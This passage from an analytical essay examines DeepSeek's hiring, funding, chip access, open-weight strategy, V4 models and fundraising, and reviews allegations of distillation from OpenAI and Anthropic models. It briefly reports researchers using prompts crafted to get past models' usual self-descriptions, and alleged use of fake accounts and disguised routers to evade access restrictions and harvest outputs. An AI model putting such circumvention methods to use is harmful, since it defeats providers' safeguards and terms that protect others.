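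The study therefore supports Liang's main point, that people trained in China could build a leading model. It fits less well with his statement that the V2 team included no returnees, though he was speaking of one team and the study covers five papers. The percentages are approximate because databases such as OpenAlex can confuse authors who share a name, and because DeepSeek's longer author lists include data annotators and business staff as well as researchers.

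Zegart and Johnston also found that 31 people had contributed to all five papers and another 114 to three or four, so about two thirds of the contributors had worked on several projects in succession. This fits Liang's claim in the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, because the know-how its members built up together was harder for rivals to copy than a published design.

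None of this shows that DeepSeek succeeded because of how it hired. Other Chinese AI companies recruit from the same universities. A proper test of Peng's suggestion would compare DeepSeek's staff and management with those of competitors that had similar resources but weaker models, which the Hoover study does not do.

Competitors did come to value DeepSeek's people highly. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites a 2026 survey of DeepSeek departures by the Shanghai news site The Paper, which found that core contributors had left for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. The losses affected work on language models, agents, text recognition and other areas. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese report from about March, adds that most employees had stayed and no whole group had left.

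Money was part of the problem. DeepSeek had never sold shares to outsiders, so nobody knew what its employees' stakes were worth, while share prices were rising at its listed rivals MiniMax and Zhipu. LabIndex reports that staff had begun to question the value of their agreements and that Liang was trying to establish a valuation. In 2024 he had said that his researchers often cared more about doing research than making money. Fortune, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek was not short of cash and wanted outside investment mainly to persuade researchers to stay. ChinaTalk's sources gave a second reason, the cost of training larger models.

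### Money and chips as the explanation

The commentator Kevin Xu, whom Peng had quoted on V3, gave more weight to DeepSeek's circumstances. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, Xu pointed out that the laboratory was under no pressure to earn revenue, so its researchers were free to keep improving their models. It also ran its own data centre, as quantitative funds usually do, and could adjust the whole system for speed and efficiency. Xu thought it had probably done so since 2019.

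High-Flyer's size made this possible. Global Neighbours' *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* says that High-Flyer managed nearly $14 billion in 2021. TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025) says that its assets peaked at more than $12 billion, then fell by over a third after the fund lost money for its investors. The remainder would roughly match the $8 billion that Peng reported. Most of this money belonged to clients and could not be spent on AI research, but the fund earned fees for managing it. Liang told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity each year and could redirect that money if DeepSeek needed it.

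The timing of the chip purchases mattered as much as the money. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, after High-Flyer had built Firefly II and before Liang founded DeepSeek. A new company with the same staff and budget could not legally have bought 10,000 A100s in 2023. Liang also said that DeepSeek's constraint was chips, not money.

Chips and money cannot be the whole explanation either. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were far richer than High-Flyer, yet DeepSeek developed latent attention and set off the price war. On the day R1 came out, Moonshot, which had no hedge fund behind it, released a model that nearly matched it. ChinaTalk notes that less well-funded laboratories later repeated DeepSeek's approach, although they had its published methods to work from.

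Liang's way of managing people also depended on his chips. A laboratory can let any young researcher start an experiment without approval only if it has computing power to spare, and beginners learning by trial and error use a lot of it. Liang came close to saying this in 2023, when he told Yu that innovation is expensive and sometimes wasteful, and that poor people have to put cost and efficiency first. His interviews are a founder's account of his own company, and few outsiders have been able to check how DeepSeek works from day to day. The available evidence suggests that hiring and management help explain why DeepSeek did more with its chips than richer companies did, but that High-Flyer's early chip purchases made the work possible.

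## Distillation, open weights and how Peng's readings have held up, February 2025 to late 2026

Within two days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI said it had found such evidence itself. Peng wrote about the dispute on 2 February in *Inside the OpenAI-DeepSeek Distillation Saga*, the first of three articles he published about DeepSeek that month.

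### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, usually through its API, and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, where possible with automatic checks like those used for R1-Zero. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, which makes that model more likely to write what the stronger one wrote. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights.

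DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model, making six small versions by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 answers. It also allows anyone else to distil R1. The same number of answers from GPT-4o, at 1,000 tokens each, would have cost about $12,000 at that model's launch price.

MacRumors' *OpenAI Alleges DeepSeek Used Its Models for AI Training* (2025) calls distillation common in AI development. OpenAI's complaint was that DeepSeek did not have permission, because OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

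### What DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI

In his subtitle, Peng referred to DeepSeek's "potential use of OpenAI outputs for training". He was right to say "potential", since OpenAI had not published its evidence.

Some outside evidence exists, though it is weak. Researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts designed to get past the models' usual descriptions of themselves. DeepSeek-V3's responses named OpenAI as its creator, and those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max named Anthropic's Claude, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. But people have posted a great deal of ChatGPT's writing online, so training data taken from the web will include some of it. DeepSeek gave this explanation in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, saying V3's base model had been trained on ordinary web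 pages and e-books, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models.

Copying explains R1's reasoning less well. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have saved the full text. And R1-Zero improved by solving problems that a program graded, a method that doesn't require a stronger model.

### The allegations of 2026

American companies made more detailed accusations a year later. In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from American models automatically. DeepSeek did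 not immediately respond to Reuters. The newsletter Sinocism suspected that OpenAI had timed the memo deliberately, because people expected a new DeepSeek model within days.

Anthropic followed on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Bouchard (2026) recounts in *AI Distillation Explained*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account.

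Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. That is too little text to train a large model from scratch, but it could be useful late in training, when a few hundred thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. Anthropic also said DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria. Such grades could provide the score for reinforcement learning on tasks like essay writing.

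Chinese replies have mostly defended distillation as a technique. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry practice and objects to American talk of theft and threats to national security. The essay is right about the technique, but Anthropic also objected to fake accounts and disguised traffic. By the time the essay appeared in May, the White House had issued a policy memorandum against distillation and both houses of Congress were working on legislation.

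Anthropic made another accusation in September, which Peng reported in his digest of the 13th. The company claimed that three Chinese laboratories had routed millions of their users' queries through Claude to gather training data. This would give a laboratory both realistic questions and good answers to them. Beijing rejected the allegation and warned of retaliation.

The 2026 accusations are much more specific than those of January 2025, and it now seems likely that people at DeepSeek did collect outputs from American models. But the accusers are competitors describing their own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Their evidence is also mostly about later conduct and does not settle how much V3 or R1 relied on OpenAI's models. Peng's caution about V3 and R1 still looks justified.

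### The next Android?

Peng's second February article, *RedNote Investor on DeepSeek*, presents the views of Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist at GSR Ventures who had backed the social app RedNote and the ride-hailing company Didi. Zhu admired DeepSeek, although he had refused to invest in Chinese developers of language models. He had told the South China Morning Post, in *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI*, that he believed in "applications and those that can commercialise immediately".

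Liang had already answered Zhu in the July 2024 interview, when Yu asked about investors like him, who put quick revenue ahead of basic research. In the translation published by MR Online, Liang said that this approach suited short-term ventures, but that the American companies with the most lasting profits had grown out of long-term research. Seven months later, Zhu said that DeepSeek had almost convinced him to believe in AGI.

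The headline gives Zhu's prediction that DeepSeek would be "the next Android of the AI era". Google gives its Android operating system to phone makers free of charge, and thousands of companies build phones and apps on it. If DeepSeek's models were used in the same way, other companies could build products on them without paying to train their own. The prediction fitted Zhu's existing views on investing, which had changed less than his opinion of DeepSeek. At a Beijing forum in March 2025 he was still urging start-ups not to train foundation models, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025).

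The comparison with Android fails because DeepSeek has less control over the companies that use its models than Google has over phone makers. Google earns money from the search engine and app store that come with most Android phones, and a phone maker cannot easily replace them. DeepSeek has released its main models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying. A company that builds on DeepSeek can also switch to another open-weight model fairly easily.

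### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

Liang calls this approach "open source", as most of the industry does, although DeepSeek keeps its training data private. In the 2024 interview he argued that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, because secrecy gives only brief protection in a fast-moving field. Even OpenAI's closed approach, he said, had not stopped others from catching up. He said publishing also gave DeepSeek's researchers the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work and made it easier for the company to attract talent. He also expected it to bring the company "soft power", in the translation quoted by Fidelity.

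DeepSeek gained credibility abroad as well. A commentary in Sixth Tone notes that critics accused the company of using banned chips and stealing from OpenAI even though anyone could examine its models. The author thinks foreigners might have dismissed the whole project if Liang had kept the models closed.

Releasing open weights costs DeepSeek revenue. After R1 came out, many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that the company earns nothing when customers run a model on their own machines, so its income from businesses must come from selling tokens through its API. Cloud companies can sell the same models too, as they could with V2.

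Figures DeepSeek published in February 2025 suggest that it could still make money this way. It estimated that the chips serving its users cost about $87,000 a day, again assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Daily revenue would have been about $562,000 if every token had sold at R1's price. Actual revenue was much lower because the chatbot was free, V3 was priced below R1, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. Even so, the gap was wide enough that a company could give away its weights and still run a profitable API, provided it ran the model as efficiently as its competitors did.

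### How far competitors followed

Other Chinese companies also moved toward open releases within a year. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. These counts include small models and minor variants. ByteDance opened selected components, such as a coding model, but still competed mainly through its own apps, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

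In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, a decision The Information traced to DeepSeek.

Peng's article of 2 February 2025 also introduced Qwen2.5-Max, then Alibaba's most powerful model, whose weights the company kept private. Alibaba kept releasing smaller models while selling access to the largest ones. It changed this policy only in August 2026, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In the meantime, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) took turns at the top of the open-weight rankings.

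DeepSeek popularised the strategy but lost its lead. By the time it released V4 in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed about as well on most public tests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. That summer Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important tests, the German broadcaster DW reported. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which narrowly beat K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and computer tasks.

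Zhu's prediction has therefore fit Chinese open-weight models as a group better than DeepSeek alone. Peng reported in his September digest that the American company Perplexity had built a product on Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In the 11 October digest, he described open weights as central to Chinese laboratories' "international reach", but also noted that the American start-up Reflection had launched an open model to compete with them.

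### The large companies change course

Peng made his boldest claim in *China's ChatGPT Moment*, the last of the three February articles. The headline credits DeepSeek with rewriting the rules in 30 days, and the subtitle says the 20-month-old company had reached 100 million downloads and was forcing China's technology giants to rethink.

Events that month support him. Two of China's largest internet companies were putting a competitor's model into their most important products. Tencent tested R1 inside WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and the load on its servers was so heavy that the company moved the AI search function to a separate chatbot, Yuanbao. Tencent had more than 200,000 graphics chips at the time, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025). Baidu added R1 to its search service beside its own ERNIE model and drew more than 10 million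 users in the first hour.

Baidu also announced that it would open a model by 30 June, a plan Peng put in a headline on 16 February. This was a sharp reversal, because Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had been one of the bluntest Chinese critics of open source, according to ChinaTalk. Peng used to run Baidu's communications, so Caixin's report of the same plan is useful corroboration.

Zhang Chi, a researcher who joined ByteDance in early 2025, recalls in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that the team had believed it had caught up with GPT-4o, at least by its own standard. After R1, "basically the entire department" was trying to build a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. Smaller companies benefited from R1. Wu Chenglin, whose start-up DeepWisdom had nearly failed three times, raised $30 million in the year after its release. Wu told AFP, for *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after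 DeepSeek shock* (2026), that DeepSeek had given people confidence.

None of these companies gave up its own models, though. Tencent continued developing Hunyuan, and Alibaba kept R1 out of its shopping apps while it prepared a new model, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reignites the Internet Gateway Battle* (2025). The companies used DeepSeek's model while they caught up, and they already had apps with hundreds of millions of users.

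ByteDance gained the most from this. Its chatbot Doubao overtook DeepSeek's and had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025, Caixin Global reported. ByteDance's models were then processing 50 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek had reported about 0.8 trillion for a day in February 2025, at the height of its fame, though AI use grew everywhere over the next ten months. Much of ByteDance's total must come from businesses and other products, since 50 trillion tokens would average about 500,000 per daily Doubao user.

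Peng was right that DeepSeek made the large companies change course, but DeepSeek's popularity did not last. By June 2025 he had turned to its rival ByteDance, in *TikTok's Parent ByteDance Quietly Builds Its AI Empire*.

### V4 and the limits of efficiency

In April 2025 Peng wrote about a new DeepSeek training method "ahead of" a model called R2. DeepSeek instead updated V3 and released its next major model, V4, a year later. Insiders quoted by ChinaTalk attributed part of the delay to a serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company was adapting its work to different chips. They also said DeepSeek had postponed work on image generation because it lacked computing power and cash.

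V4 came in two sizes, which Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches New AI Model as Funding Rumors Spread* (2026) describes. Compared with DeepSeek's other models, both support Peng's view that sparsity has guided the company's designs.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 (May 2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
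| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 8–16 billion | 1.4–2.9% |

DeepSeek used these savings to cut prices with V4-Flash and to build a larger model, V4-Pro. V4-Flash went back to V2's prices, at $0.14 per million input tokens (manishklach, 2026), and its output cost 87% less than R1's. V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3, so training it on the same amount of text would have taken about a third more computing. V4-Pro also cost users more than comparable models from Moonshot and Zhipu, so DeepSeek was no longer the cheapest choice at every level.

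Better efficiency has not ended the shortage of chips. Liang told investors in 2026 that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. This agrees with what Peng reported in January 2025.

Huawei's chips offer a partial solution. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on them, and Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported Huawei's "full support". Accounts differ on whose idea this was. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Beijing directed it, while Jing Yang of The Information found that DeepSeek had begun adapting its software before Huawei knew, as she explained in *How to Actually Read the China's AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (Analyse Podcast, 2026). But running a model takes far less computing than training one, and American officials say that DeepSeek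 trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek named the chips it used in V3's technical report but not in V4's.

### The money Liang had done without

In March 2025 Liang was still turning investors away, reportedly because he feared outside money might affect his plan to keep the models open and free, as Nover wrote in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. He accepted outside money fourteen months later, when DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), 40% of it from Liang himself, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026).

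The reported valuations of the company, which ranged from $45 billion to $52 billion, are consistent. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) gave $45 billion as the value before the investment, and adding the $7.4 billion invested brings it to about $52 billion. Outside investors contributed about $4.4 billion, which would have bought them between 8% and 9% of DeepSeek. Yang reported that they received no voting rights, so Liang gave up very little control. Liang told them that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open and could still make money.

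DeepSeek had once refused investors, but its plans have grown quickly since. Peng's September digest reported that the company had hired four underwriters to prepare a listing in Shanghai and that a funding round before the listing might value it at about $74 billion. His October digest put the new round at $12 billion or more, which exceeds what High-Flyer had managed for its clients in most years, and listed Tencent among the backers.

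Both digests carry Peng's notice about AI drafting, and he missed some errors when checking them. The September issue calls V4.1-Flash a "new flagship" and later describes it as the smallest model in its family. It also refers to "the three Chinese labs" that Anthropic accused without naming them, though the articles it links to name DeepSeek and Moonshot. The October issue describes DeepSeek as considering "doubling" the $12 billion round to $15 billion, which would make sense only if the original target had been about $7.5 billion.
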